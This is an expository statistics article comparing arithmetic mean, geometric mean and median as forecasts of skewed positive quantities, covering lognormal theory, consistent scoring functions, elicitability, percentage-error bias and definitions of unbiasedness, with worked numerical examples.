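# Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and median as forecasts of skewed positive quantities

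## Three averages of skewed positive data

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median each summarise a collection of positive numbers, or a probability distribution over positive numbers, as a single value. When the numbers lie evenly around their centre, the three nearly agree. Costs, durations, sales, case counts and financial volatilities are rarely distributed this way. They cannot fall below zero but can rise far above it, so most values are modest and a few are many times larger. Statisticians call such data right-skewed, after the long tail on the right of the histogram, and their arithmetic mean can be twice the median or more. Anyone who forecasts such a quantity with one number has to choose which average to use, and the choice affects how accurate the forecast will look and whether it counts as biased.

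### Definitions and an example

The arithmetic mean of n numbers is their sum divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product. It can also be computed by averaging the numbers' logarithms and taking the exponential of the result, which is the more useful form in what follows. The median is the middle number after sorting, or the point halfway between the two middle numbers when n is even.

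The example sample throughout is the nine values 20, 40, 50, 80, 100, 125, 200, 250 and 500. Their sum is 1,365, so their arithmetic mean is 151.7. The median is the fifth value, 100. The products 20 × 500, 40 × 250, 50 × 200 and 80 × 125 all equal 10,000, so the product of all nine values is 10^18, and its ninth root, the geometric mean, is also 100. Six of the nine values lie below the arithmetic mean. Nine times the arithmetic mean gives the total of 1,365, while nine times the median or geometric mean gives only 900.

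Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, explain the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means with the numbers 2 and 8. The arithmetic mean is 5, which differs from each number by 3. The geometric mean is 4, which differs from each by a factor of 2. In the example sample, 500 is 400 units above the centre of 100 and 20 is 80 units below it. Both are a factor of five away, so the sample is symmetric in ratios but not in differences.

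Real data show gaps of similar size. For a set of baseball salaries, OnlineStatBook's *Comparing Measures of Central Tendency* reports a median of $500,000, a geometric mean of $555,000 and an arithmetic mean of $1,183,000.

All three definitions extend from a list of numbers to a probability distribution. If y is the uncertain value, the arithmetic mean is the expected value E[y], which weights each possible value by its probability. The geometric mean is exp(E[ln y]), where ln is the natural logarithm. The median is the value that y has an even chance of exceeding.

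### Where right skew comes from

Random effects that multiply produce right skew even when each effect looks balanced. Motulsky and colleagues give the example of a quantity of 10 that is randomly doubled or halved. Doubling adds 10 but halving removes only 5, and repeating the process stretches the upper side further each time. They also simulated 1,000 throws of four dice. The sums formed a symmetric histogram and the products a strongly skewed one. The exact arithmetic mean of the product is 3.5 to the fourth power, or about 150, and the exact geometric mean is about 80.

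Mitzenmacher explains in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* how repeated multiplication produces skewed quantities. If a quantity is multiplied by a random factor at each step, the logarithm of the result is the logarithm of the starting size plus the sum of the logarithms of the factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms with finite variance tends towards the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. So the logarithm of the quantity tends towards a normal distribution, and the quantity itself has a long right tail. McAlister described the resulting lognormal distribution around 1879, and around 1930 the economist Gibrat named the mechanism the law of proportionate effect. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001) write in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* that additive effects lead to normal variation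 and multiplicative effects to lognormal variation.

A multiplicative process can also widen the gap between the averages over time. In Mitzenmacher's example, an income halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3 at each step. Its expected value never changes, because 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. But its expected logarithm falls by a third of ln 2 at every step, so after nine steps the geometric mean and the median are both one eighth of the starting income. The arithmetic mean stays constant only because of rare sequences with many doublings. For example, nine doublings in a row have a probability of 1 in 19,683 and multiply the income by 512.

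### The lognormal distribution

A positive quantity y has a lognormal distribution when ln y has a normal distribution. Its parameters are μ, the mean of ln y, and σ, the standard deviation of ln y, or log standard deviation. The log standard deviation measures spread in ratios. About 68% of outcomes lie between the median divided by e^σ and the median multiplied by e^σ.

The averages have simple formulas:

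- median = e^μ
- geometric mean = e^μ
- arithmetic mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The median formula holds because half of the logarithms lie below μ, and so half of the outcomes lie below e^μ. The geometric mean is exp(E[ln y]) by definition, and E[ln y] = μ, so it also equals e^μ. The arithmetic mean is the average of e^z over a normal curve, where z = ln y. Multiplying e^z by the curve gives the exponent z − (z − μ)²/(2σ²), and completing the square turns this into μ + σ²/2 − (z − μ − σ²)²/(2σ²). The last term describes another normal curve, centred at μ + σ², whose total area is 1, so the arithmetic mean is e^(μ + σ²/2).

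Later calculations use the example of a lognormal distribution with median 100 and σ = 1. Its geometric mean is also 100, and its arithmetic mean is 100 × e^0.5 = 164.9. Its mode, the peak of the curve, is 36.8, and about two thirds of outcomes lie between 36.8 and 271.8.

The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the median is e^(σ²/2), so it depends on σ alone:

| σ | Factor e^σ | Arithmetic mean ÷ median | Share of outcomes below the arithmetic mean |
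|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.13 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 3.08 | 77% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 84% |

The gap depends on σ², so it is tiny for narrow distributions and grows quickly for wide ones. Motulsky and colleagues report suggested cutoffs of 1.2 and 1.3 for e^σ, below which a lognormal distribution is hard to tell from a normal one. At those cutoffs the arithmetic mean exceeds the median by about 2% and 3%, so the choice of average makes little practical difference.

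These formulas give the averages of a distribution, which sample averages only estimate, some more accurately than others. Motulsky and colleagues drew two sets of values from lognormal distributions with medians of 100 and 400 and a factor e^σ of 4. By the formula, the arithmetic means of those distributions are about 261 and 1,046. The samples had geometric means of 103 and 302, and arithmetic means of 294 and 575. The second arithmetic mean was little more than half the true value, because much of that value comes from rare large outcomes that a small sample can easily miss.

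### Jensen's inequality and the power means

The geometric mean can equal the arithmetic mean but never exceed it. The reason is Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, one whose graph bends downwards as the logarithm's does, the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average. The proof takes two lines:

E[ln y] ≤ ln E[y], because the logarithm is concave;

exp(E[ln y]) ≤ E[y], because the exponential function preserves order.

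Equality holds only when y does not vary at all.

Both means belong to the family of power means, defined for an exponent p other than zero as M_p = (E[y^p])^(1/p). The arithmetic mean is M_1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. The exponent −1 gives the harmonic mean and the exponent 2 gives the quadratic mean, or root mean square. Power means never decrease as p rises, which generalises the inequality just proved. In the example sample, the harmonic, geometric, arithmetic and quadratic means are 65.9, 100, 151.7 and 207.9. For a lognormal distribution, M_p = e^(μ + pσ²/2), so raising p by 1 multiplies the mean by e^(σ²/2). The same four means of the example distribution are 60.7, 100, 164.9 and 271.8.

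The exponent determines how much weight large values receive. *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (Munroe, Newton and Shah, 2026) describes the family as ranging continuously from rules that emphasise typical outcomes to rules that emphasise totals. It illustrates the weighting with two taxpayers whose elasticities differ, where elasticity is the percentage change in income when the share kept after tax changes by 1%. One earns $1,000 and has an elasticity of 0.3, and the other earns $10,000 and has an elasticity of 0.1. The geometric mean of their incomes responds with the plain average elasticity, 0.2. The arithmetic mean responds with an elasticity of only about 0.12, because the richer taxpayer earns ten elevenths of the total.

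*The Well-meaning Economist*, a 2019 discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, covers the wider family of quasilinear means. A quasilinear mean is calculated by applying a steadily increasing or decreasing function to the outcomes, taking the arithmetic mean of the results, and reversing the function. The logarithm gives the geometric mean, and no transformation gives the arithmetic mean.

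The median depends only on the order of the values, so applying an increasing function to the data applies the same function to the median. For example, the median of ln y is the logarithm of the median of y. Neither mean has this property, so converting a log-scale forecast back to dollars or days requires care.

### When the geometric mean and the median differ

The geometric mean and the median are different quantities, although both are 100 in the example sample and the example distribution. The geometric mean is the exponential of the mean logarithm, and the median is the exponential of the median logarithm. They are equal when the logarithms have the same mean and median. Symmetry of the logarithms guarantees this, and without symmetry it is a coincidence.

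The Pareto distribution, which Pareto introduced in 1897 to describe incomes, is still skewed to the right on a log scale. In its simplest form, the smallest possible value is 1 and the probability that y exceeds t is t^(−α), where a smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The logarithm of y starts at zero and has median (ln 2)/α and mean 1/α. For α = 1.2 these are 0.58 and 0.83, so the median of y is 1.78 and its geometric mean is 2.30. The arithmetic mean is α/(α − 1) = 6.0, and 88% of outcomes lie below it. At α = 1 the median is 2 and the geometric mean is 2.72, while the arithmetic mean is infinite.

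A small change in the underlying process can produce a Pareto distribution instead of a lognormal. In Mitzenmacher's example, an income that repeatedly halves or doubles tends towards a lognormal distribution if it can fall without limit. If there is a minimum income, the same steps lead to a Pareto-type distribution with a tail exponent of 1, and therefore an infinite arithmetic mean. Mitzenmacher doubts that anyone can settle which distribution better describes file sizes, the data behind the survey, and warns that misjudging the tail could have severe consequences for predictions. This matters especially for the arithmetic mean, which depends on the tail far more than the median does. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* recommends the lognormal as a standard working model, but notes that there are good grounds for using other distributions, such as the Weibull and gamma, in insurance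 and reliability work, and that distinguishing between them takes large samples.

The geometric mean can also fall below the median. An exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has a median of 69.3 and a geometric mean of 56.1 when its arithmetic mean is 100, because very short waits pull the average logarithm down. The arithmetic mean can fall below the median too, even in right-skewed data. Von Hippel (2005) quotes textbooks that give it as a rule that the mean lies further out in the long tail than the median. The rule holds for lognormal and Pareto distributions but not for some counts. The number of successes in ten trials with a 9% chance each has a mean of 0.9 and a median of 1, although its distribution is right-skewed by the usual measure.

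### The vocabulary of forecasting

A point forecast, x, is a single number that predicts a quantity whose value, the outcome y, becomes known later. It is based, at least in principle, on a predictive distribution, the probabilities the forecaster assigns to all possible outcomes. The target, called a "functional" in the technical literature, is the feature of this distribution that the point forecast is supposed to report, such as its mean or median.

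A scoring function S(x, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast x when the outcome is y, and lower penalties are better. Common choices are the squared error (x − y)², the absolute error |x − y|, the percentage error |x − y|/y and the forecast-relative error |x − y|/x. To compare forecasters, an evaluator averages the penalties over many forecasts. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, point out that modellers usually fit models with the same functions, choosing the parameters that minimise the average penalty on past data.

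Forecasters are often not told which summary of their predictive distribution to report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes an observation by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that surveys ask people for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report a mean, others a median and others something else. Two forecasters who both use the example distribution as their predictive distribution can therefore give different forecasts, 100 (the median) and 164.9 (the mean). Which of them gets the lower average penalty depends on the scoring function.

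## How the error measure determines the best forecast

The best point forecast under a scoring function S is the number x that minimizes the expected penalty E[S(x, y)], where y follows the forecaster's predictive distribution. Statisticians call this number the Bayes rule.

### Squared error, absolute error and the squared log ratio

The arithmetic mean minimises expected squared error. Let m = E[y] and write x − y as (x − m) + (m − y). Squaring and averaging gives

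E[(x − y)²] = (x − m)² + E[(y − m)²],

because the cross term, 2(x − m)E[m − y], is zero. The last term is the variance of the outcome, which no choice of x can change. The term (x − m)² is zero when x = m and positive otherwise.

The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising a forecast x by a small amount d increases the error by d for outcomes below x and reduces it by d for outcomes above x. Raising the forecast therefore helps while more than half of the probability lies above x, and lowering it helps while more than half lies below. Sometimes a range of forecasts is equally good. For one roll of a fair die, every forecast from 3 to 4 has an expected absolute error of 1.5.

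The geometric mean minimises the expected squared log ratio of forecast x to outcome y. Since ln(x/y) = ln x − ln y, this measure is the squared error on the log scale. The best ln x is therefore E[ln y], and the best x is exp(E[ln y]). If the measure is the absolute log ratio instead, the best ln x is the median of ln y. The logarithm preserves order, so the best x is the median of y.

### Consistency and elicitability

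A scoring function is consistent for a target if reporting the target always achieves the smallest expected penalty, whatever the forecaster's predictive distribution. In symbols, if t is the target's value, then

E[S(t, y)] ≤ E[S(x, y)] for every alternative forecast x.

The scoring function is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. The meteorologists Murphy and Daan introduced the term in 1985 for scores that match the instruction a forecaster has received. Gneiting points out that a scoring function is consistent for a target exactly when the target is the best forecast under it. The derivations above therefore show that squared error is consistent for the arithmetic mean, absolute error for the median and the squared log ratio for the geometric mean.

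Strict consistency holds only for distributions with finite expected penalties. The Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.2 has an arithmetic mean of 6.0 but an infinite variance, so every forecast has an infinite expected squared error. Subtracting y² from the squared error fixes this, because adding a term that depends only on the outcome y never changes the best forecast. The resulting penalty, x² − 2xy, has a finite expected value that is smallest at the forecast x = 6.0.

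Different scoring functions can have the same best forecast. Squared error is a Bregman function, and according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), the Bregman functions are, under mild conditions, exactly the scoring functions that are strictly consistent for the mean. For the median, *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) lists the form |G(x) − G(y)|, where G is an increasing function. Absolute error and the absolute log ratio both have this form.

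A target is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and median are all elicitable, but some familiar summaries, such as the variance, are not. Osband showed in 1985 that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable target, any mixture of them must have that value too, because a forecast that minimizes the expected penalty under both distributions also minimizes it under a weighted average of them. The variance does not have this property. A certain outcome of 50 and a certain outcome of 150 both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 2,500.

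Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk, the average of the outcomes beyond a high quantile, is not elicitable either, although banks and investors use it widely to measure risk. Gneiting left open whether the mode is elicitable. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich that it is not.

### Osband's revelation principle

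Osband also found a general way to carry a result from one target to another. Suppose S is consistent for a target T, and g is a one-to-one function with inverse g⁻¹. Then S(g⁻¹(x), y) is consistent for g(T). The evaluator applies g⁻¹ to the forecast x and scores the result with S, so the expected penalty is smallest when g⁻¹(x) = T, which means x = g(T).

The scoring function (m − ln y)², where m is the forecast on the log scale, is consistent for the mean of the logarithm, E[ln y]. If the forecaster instead reports x = e^m, then m = ln x and the scoring function becomes (ln x − ln y)². By Osband's principle, with g as the exponential function, this is consistent for the geometric mean, exp(E[ln y]).

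Applying the same g to the arithmetic mean of y gives the scoring function (ln x − y)², which is consistent for e^(E[y]), a very different number from the geometric mean. To target the geometric mean, the logarithm has to apply to the outcome as well as to the forecast.

The argument also covers the power means. The scoring function (x^p − y^p)² is consistent for M_p, because the best x^p is E[y^p].

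### Percentage errors and the β-median

Percentage error, |x − y|/y, and forecast-relative error, |x − y|/x, are less straightforward, because each divides the absolute error by a quantity that varies. Gneiting treats them together with the formula

S_β(x, y) = |1 − (y/x)^β|.

Setting β = −1 gives the percentage error, and β = 1 gives the forecast-relative error. The formula also factors into two parts:

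S_β(x, y) = y^β × |x^(−β) − y^(−β)|.

The penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y is y^β × |x^(−β) − y^(−β)|. Without the weight y^β, the best forecast would be the median, because the rest of the penalty is the absolute difference between x and y after a transformation that either preserves or reverses their order. If the predictive distribution has density f(y), the expected penalty is the integral of y^β f(y) × |x^(−β) − y^(−β)|. Apart from a constant, this is the expected penalty without the weight under a new distribution, whose density is proportional to y^β f(y). The best forecast is therefore the median of the new distribution, which Gneiting calls the β-median.

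Percentage error weights each outcome y by 1/y, so an outcome of 20 counts five times as much as an outcome of 100. The reweighted distribution shifts towards small values, which lowers its median. Forecast-relative error weights each outcome by y, so large outcomes count more and the median rises.

For a lognormal distribution, multiplying the density by y^β moves the mean of ln y from μ to μ + βσ² and leaves σ unchanged. The proof is by completing the square, as for the arithmetic mean. The β-median is therefore e^(μ + βσ²), which is 36.8 for β = −1 and 271.8 for β = 1 in the example distribution.

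Reweighting also gives the best forecast under the squared percentage error, (x − y)²/y². The weight is 1/y², so the best forecast is the arithmetic mean of the reweighted distribution, E[1/y]/E[1/y²]. Park and Stefanski derived this result in 1998. For a lognormal distribution, the best forecast equals e^(μ − 1.5σ²), or 22.3 in the example. The squared forecast-relative error, (x − y)²/x², has the forecast in the denominator, so reweighting does not apply directly. Its expected value is 1 − 2E[y]/x + E[y²]/x², and setting the derivative to zero gives x = E[y²]/E[y].

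| Scoring function | Best forecast | For a lognormal distribution | Example distribution | Share of outcomes below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Arithmetic mean | e^(μ + σ²/2) | 164.9 | 69% |
| Absolute error | Median | e^μ | 100 | 50% |
| Squared log ratio | Geometric mean | e^μ | 100 | 50% |
| Percentage error | Median after weighting by 1/y | e^(μ − σ²) | 36.8 | 16% |
| Forecast-relative error | Median after weighting by y | e^(μ + σ²) | 271.8 | 84% |
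| Squared percentage error | E[1/y] ÷ E[1/y²] | e^(μ − 1.5σ²) | 22.3 | 7% |
| Squared forecast-relative error | E[y²] ÷ E[y] | e^(μ + 1.5σ²) | 448.2 | 93% |

The largest of these forecasts is 20 times the smallest, although they all come from the same distribution and each is correct for its scoring function. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots another lognormal distribution, for which the best forecast is about 4.5 under squared error, 2.5 under absolute error and 1 under percentage error.

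Some of the matches in the table are specific to the lognormal distribution. The forecast of 36.8 is also the mode of the example distribution, but the best forecast under percentage error is not generally the mode. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a mode of 1. The best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under percentage error. According to the commentary, only the forecasts for squared error reliably add up across products or regions.

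The added penalty for using a forecast that is best under a different error measure varies greatly between measures. The next table gives the expected penalties of four forecasts of the example distribution, with squared error reported as the square root of its expected value.

| Forecast | Root of squared error | Absolute error | Squared log ratio | Percentage error | Forecast-relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
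| 36.8 | 251 | 132 | 2.00 | 68% | 360% |
| 100 | 226 | 113 | 1.00 | 113% | 113% |
| 164.9 | 216 | 126 | 1.25 | 197% | 77% |
| 271.8 | 241 | 186 | 2.00 | 360% | 68% |

Reporting the median instead of the arithmetic mean raises the root of the expected squared error by only about 4%. Under percentage error, reporting the arithmetic mean gives almost three times the penalty of reporting 36.8.

### Gneiting's simulation

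Gneiting built a simulation in which one forecaster knows more than the others but still scores worse on common error measures. The outcome is a highly volatile daily asset value. Each day it is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance v, so its expected value is v. Each day's v is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's v, plus 0.20 times the previous day's outcome. The long-run average of v is 1.

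Three forecasters each predict 100,000 daily values. The statistician knows the process and the current v, and forecasts v. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows and also which scoring function the evaluator will use. The table shows their average penalties, with percentage and forecast-relative errors as fractions, so 1 means 100%.

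| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Forecast-relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the original three, the statistician wins only on squared error, the one measure here that is consistent for the arithmetic mean.

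The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error because the outcomes are skewed. Given v, the median outcome is 0.455v, and about 68% of outcomes fall below v. The expected absolute error is v for a forecast of zero, 0.86v for a forecast of the median, and 0.97v for a forecast of v. The pessimist's forecast is far too low and the statistician's is more than twice the median, but their expected absolute errors happen to be almost the same.

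The optimist has the lower forecast-relative error because |x − y|/x is always below 1 when the forecast x is above the outcome y, but has no upper limit when x is below y. The optimist's average absolute error of 4.35 divided by the forecast of 5 is 0.87, while the pessimist's 0.96 divided by 0.05 is about 19.

Percentage error stays below 1 when a forecast is too low but has no upper limit when a forecast is too high. In this simulation, outcomes can be so close to zero that the expected value of 1/y is infinite. The average percentage errors are therefore enormous and roughly proportional to the forecast. The pessimist's forecast is a hundredth of the optimist's, so the pessimist's score is also about a hundredth as large.

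Mr. Bayes has no better information about the asset than the statistician, but he changes his forecast to suit the error measure. He forecasts v for squared error, 0.455v for absolute error and 2.366v for forecast-relative error. For percentage error he forecasts 10⁻¹⁰, which has an average penalty of 1.00. No positive forecast is best for percentage error, since a smaller one always has a lower expected penalty. Announcing the measure makes the contest fair, but a forecast of practically zero is useless to anyone who wants to know the asset's value.

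Gneiting therefore recommends that anyone requesting a forecast either disclose the scoring function in advance or name an elicitable target and score the forecasts with a function consistent for it. A competition that uses several measures with different targets should let participants submit a different forecast for each measure. Similarly, for rainfall forecasts from global weather models, *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* advises evaluators to decide which forecasting behaviour they want to encourage and choose the scoring function accordingly.

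### A mismatch that rewards a wrong model

The pessimist and optimist in Gneiting's simulation ignore all information about the current day, so an evaluator who plotted their forecasts would soon notice a problem. Taggart and colleagues built a subtler example about the time until a product fails. Each of 10,000 simulated lifetimes is the sum of three independent random parts, which average 3, 2 and 1 months. The best forecaster, a pessimist and an optimist all see the lengths of the first two parts. The best forecaster also knows the true distribution of the third part, while the pessimist believes it averages half a month and the optimist believes it averages three months.

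All the forecasters report the arithmetic means of their predictive distributions. Under squared error, the best forecaster has a lower average penalty than the pessimist (0.987 against 1.229). Under absolute error, the pessimist has the lower average penalty (0.706 against 0.729). This difference is statistically significant, so a larger sample would not correct the ranking. When the forecasters report their medians instead, the best forecaster again has the lower average penalty under absolute error (0.686 against 0.754).

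The reversal comes from two mistakes that partly cancel. The remaining part of the lifetime is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 month and a median of 0.69 months. The best forecaster adds 1 month to the known parts, which is 0.31 months above the median. The pessimist adds 0.5 months, which is 0.19 months below it. The pessimist's forecast is nearer the median because the pessimist underestimates the mean, so it receives the lower penalty under absolute error.

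The optimist's ranking also depends on whether the error measure matches the type of forecast reported. When forecasters report means and are scored by absolute error, the optimist does worse than a forecaster who sees none of the three parts (2.106 against 1.954). When they report medians under the same measure, the optimist does much better than that forecaster (1.330 against 1.939).

Taggart and colleagues also show that elicitability depends on what the evaluator can observe. If the evaluator stops watching at a fixed time, when some products have not yet failed, quantiles such as the median can still have suitable scoring functions, provided the evaluator compares forecasts only up to the cut-off. The arithmetic mean cannot have one, because it depends on how long the surviving products last.

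### Why percentage error selects low forecasts

Businesses have used percentage error more than is advisable in theory. Gneiting compiled three surveys, published in 1995, 2006 and 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used it to evaluate forecasts and at most 10% used squared error. Businesses usually average it over many forecasts, which gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

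The measure is attractive because it has no units. A forecast of 10 for a demand of 8 is off by 25%, whether the units are pallets or dollars. But *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, notes that swapping the two numbers changes the percentage, so a forecast of 8 for a demand of 10 is off by only 20%. The chapter adds that small demands dominate the average error and give forecasters an incentive to forecast low.

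If one number is used to forecast all nine values in the example sample, 40 gives the lowest MAPE, at 62%. A forecast of 100, which is both the median and the geometric mean, has a MAPE of 98%, and the arithmetic mean of 151.7 has a MAPE of 160%. The outcome of 20 accounts for almost half of the arithmetic mean's total percentage error. Nine forecasts of 40 add up to 360, far below the outcomes' total of 1,365.

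The same thing happens when an organisation uses MAPE to choose between forecasting methods. For lognormal outcomes with σ = 0.5, MAPE is lowest when forecasts are 22% below the median and 31% below the arithmetic mean. A method that forecasts this low will therefore have a lower MAPE than one that uses the same information to forecast the median, and an organisation that repeats the comparison will keep choosing such methods. Rostami-Tabar warns that a lower MAPE may even earn the forecaster a better bonus while the forecasts are too low for sound business decisions.

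*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (2016) reports the effect in a comparison of ways to combine stock price forecasts from a database of brokers' estimates. Methods that always gave results below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, and methods that always gave higher results ranked better on forecast-relative errors.

Practitioners have tried to correct this imbalance by dividing the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. This symmetric percentage error depends only on the ratio between the two numbers. For an outcome of 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 both have an error of 67%. The best forecast for the example distribution is 100, because the error increases with the absolute log ratio of forecast to outcome and the logarithms of the outcomes are distributed symmetrically around ln 100. *Error measures* points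 out that errors of equal size in units still receive different penalties. For an outcome of 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%.

### Tofallis's proposal

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposes replacing the percentage error with the log ratio, ln(x/y). Both are unitless and express error relative to size, but the log ratio treats forecasts that are too high and too low by the same factor alike. A forecast of twice the true value gives 0.69, and a forecast of half the true value gives −0.69. In simulations where a random factor multiplies the true value, so that the scatter grows with the size of the quantity, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. Tofallis also proved that a regression that minimises the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean,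 which has well-understood properties. Minimising MAPE instead leads to the (−1)-median, which few users would recognise or ask for.

The simulations support the proposal most strongly for data like those they contain. When errors multiply and their logarithms are symmetric, forecasts of the geometric mean are too high about as often as they are too low. This balance can fail for other distributions. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 100, the forecast that minimizes the expected squared log ratio is 56.1, and 57% of outcomes exceed it. Very small outcomes pull the forecast down here too, because the squared log ratio is as large for an outcome a hundredth of the forecast as for one a hundred times the forecast. Outcomes of zero have no logarithm. Minimizing the expected absolute log ratio instead gives the median, 69.3, and reduces the influence of extreme ratios.

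Using the log ratio also means treating a forecast of half the outcome as exactly as bad as a forecast of double the outcome. That may not suit a shop that loses a sale when it orders too little but only pays for storage when it orders too much. And although the log ratio removes the pull below the median for lognormal data, the best forecast under it is not the arithmetic mean. A company that forecasts 100 for each of many independent projects with the example distribution will have the best possible log-ratio score, but its total budget will be about 39% below the total cost it should expect.

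## What it means for a forecast to be unbiased

In everyday use, a forecast is biased if it is systematically too high or too low. For a skewed quantity, different ways of checking this can give opposite answers. The company at the end of the previous section forecasts 100 for every project and overspends in total, although half of its projects cost less than forecast. Its forecasts are biased if it compares total cost with the total forecast, but not if it counts how many projects cost more or less than forecast.

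### Three conditions and their targets

Let the error be the forecast minus the outcome, x − y, so that a negative error means the forecast was too low. Three conditions are in use:

- A forecast is mean-unbiased if its errors average zero: E[x − y] = 0.
- A forecast is median-unbiased if outcomes fall above and below it equally often: P(y > x) = P(y < x).
- A forecast is geometrically unbiased if its log ratios average zero: E[ln(x/y)] = 0.

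When a forecaster summarises a predictive distribution for y with one number x, the condition for being unbiased determines x. The expected error, x − E[y], is zero only when x is the arithmetic mean. Outcomes fall equally often above and below x only when x is the median. The expected log ratio, ln x − E[ln y], is zero only when x is the geometric mean.

An identification function is a function of the forecast x and the outcome y whose expected value is zero exactly when x equals the target. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, list x − y for the mean and, for the median, a function that equals ½ when the outcome is below the forecast and −½ otherwise. The log ratio, log(x/y), is an identification function for the geometric mean. A forecast is calibrated for a target when the target's identification function averages zero, so Fissler, Lorentzen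 and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, describe calibration as a generalisation of unbiasedness.

These conditions follow from the error measures of the previous section. As the forecast x rises, the squared error changes at the rate 2(x − y), the absolute error at +1 or −1, and the squared log ratio at 2 ln(x/y)/x. The best forecast minimizes the expected penalty, so the average rate of change there is zero. Setting each average to zero gives the three conditions above.

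Taking logs preserves median-unbiasedness, as it preserves the median itself, but not mean-unbiasedness. In the example distribution, a forecast of 164.9 is mean-unbiased for y, but its logarithm, 5.11, is higher than the mean of ln y, 4.61.

### The example distribution

The table applies the three checks, and a fourth that businesses often use, to three forecasts of the example distribution. The fourth check is the mean percentage error, which is the average of (x − y)/y with its sign kept, so forecasts that are too high and too low can cancel.

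| Forecast | Mean error | Outcomes above the forecast | Mean log ratio | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.7 (harmonic mean) | −104.2 | 69.1% | −0.5 | 0% |
| 100 (median and geometric mean) | −64.9 | 50% | 0 | +64.9% |
| 164.9 (arithmetic mean) | 0 | 30.9% | +0.5 | +171.8% |

The forecast of 100 is too low by 64.9 units on average but too high by 64.9% of the outcome on average, and half of the outcomes exceed it. The two averages have opposite signs because large outcomes dominate the mean error, while small outcomes dominate the mean percentage error. An outcome of 500 gives an error of −400 units but only −80%, while an outcome of 20 gives +80 units and +400%.

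The forecast of 164.9 has a mean log ratio of 0.5, so it is too high by a typical factor of e^0.5, or 1.65.

The harmonic mean has a mean percentage error of zero because E[(x − y)/y] = x E[1/y] − 1, which is zero when x = 1/E[1/y]. The forecast that minimises the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is lower, at 36.8, and its mean percentage error is −39%. A forecaster who minimises MAPE will therefore seem to forecast too low even when the evaluator measures bias in percentages.

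### Unbiasedness relative to a loss

In 1951 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a definition of unbiasedness that depends on the loss function, the statistician's name for a scoring function used to judge estimates. Let θ be an unknown true value, and let δ be an estimate of it that varies from sample to sample. The estimate is unbiased relative to the loss L if

E[L(δ, θ)] ≤ E[L(δ, θ′)] for every wrong value θ′,

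where δ follows the distribution it has when θ is true. In other words, the estimate is on average at least as close to the truth as to any other value, with L as the measure of distance.

Under squared error, E[(δ − θ′)²] is smallest when θ′ is the mean of δ, so the definition requires the mean of the estimates to equal θ, which is the textbook meaning of "unbiased". Under absolute error, an estimate is unbiased when θ is a median of its distribution, a theorem given in *Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026). Under the squared log ratio, the geometric mean of the estimates must equal θ.

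When the forecast x is fixed and the outcome y varies, x is unbiased under a given loss function if no other forecast has a lower expected loss. Mean-, median- and geometric unbiasedness apply this definition to three different loss functions.

Gorajek's *The Well-meaning Economist* extends the idea to every quasilinear mean. Let f be the transformation that defines the mean, such as the logarithm. An estimate x is quasi-unbiased if E[f(x)] = E[f(y)], which means that it is unbiased on the transformed scale. Gorajek proves that the loss that justifies the transformed mean as a target, (f(x) − f(y))², also makes quasi-unbiasedness the right way to centre an estimate. The reason is visible in the expected loss. If x comes from past data and is independent of the new outcome, then

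E[(f(x) − f(y))²] = (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)])² + Var f(x) + Var f(y).

Adding a constant to f(x) changes only the first term, and that term is zero when the estimate is quasi-unbiased.

Suppose an analyst estimates the geometric mean of the example distribution from four observations. The logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed around ln 100 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the estimates average 113.3. By the textbook definition they are biased upwards by 13%, although their log ratios to the true value average zero. Dividing every estimate by 1.133 removes the textbook bias but raises the expected squared log ratio of a new outcome to the estimate from 1.250 to 1.266. Gorajek uses this reasoning to argue against standard bias corrections in log regressions.

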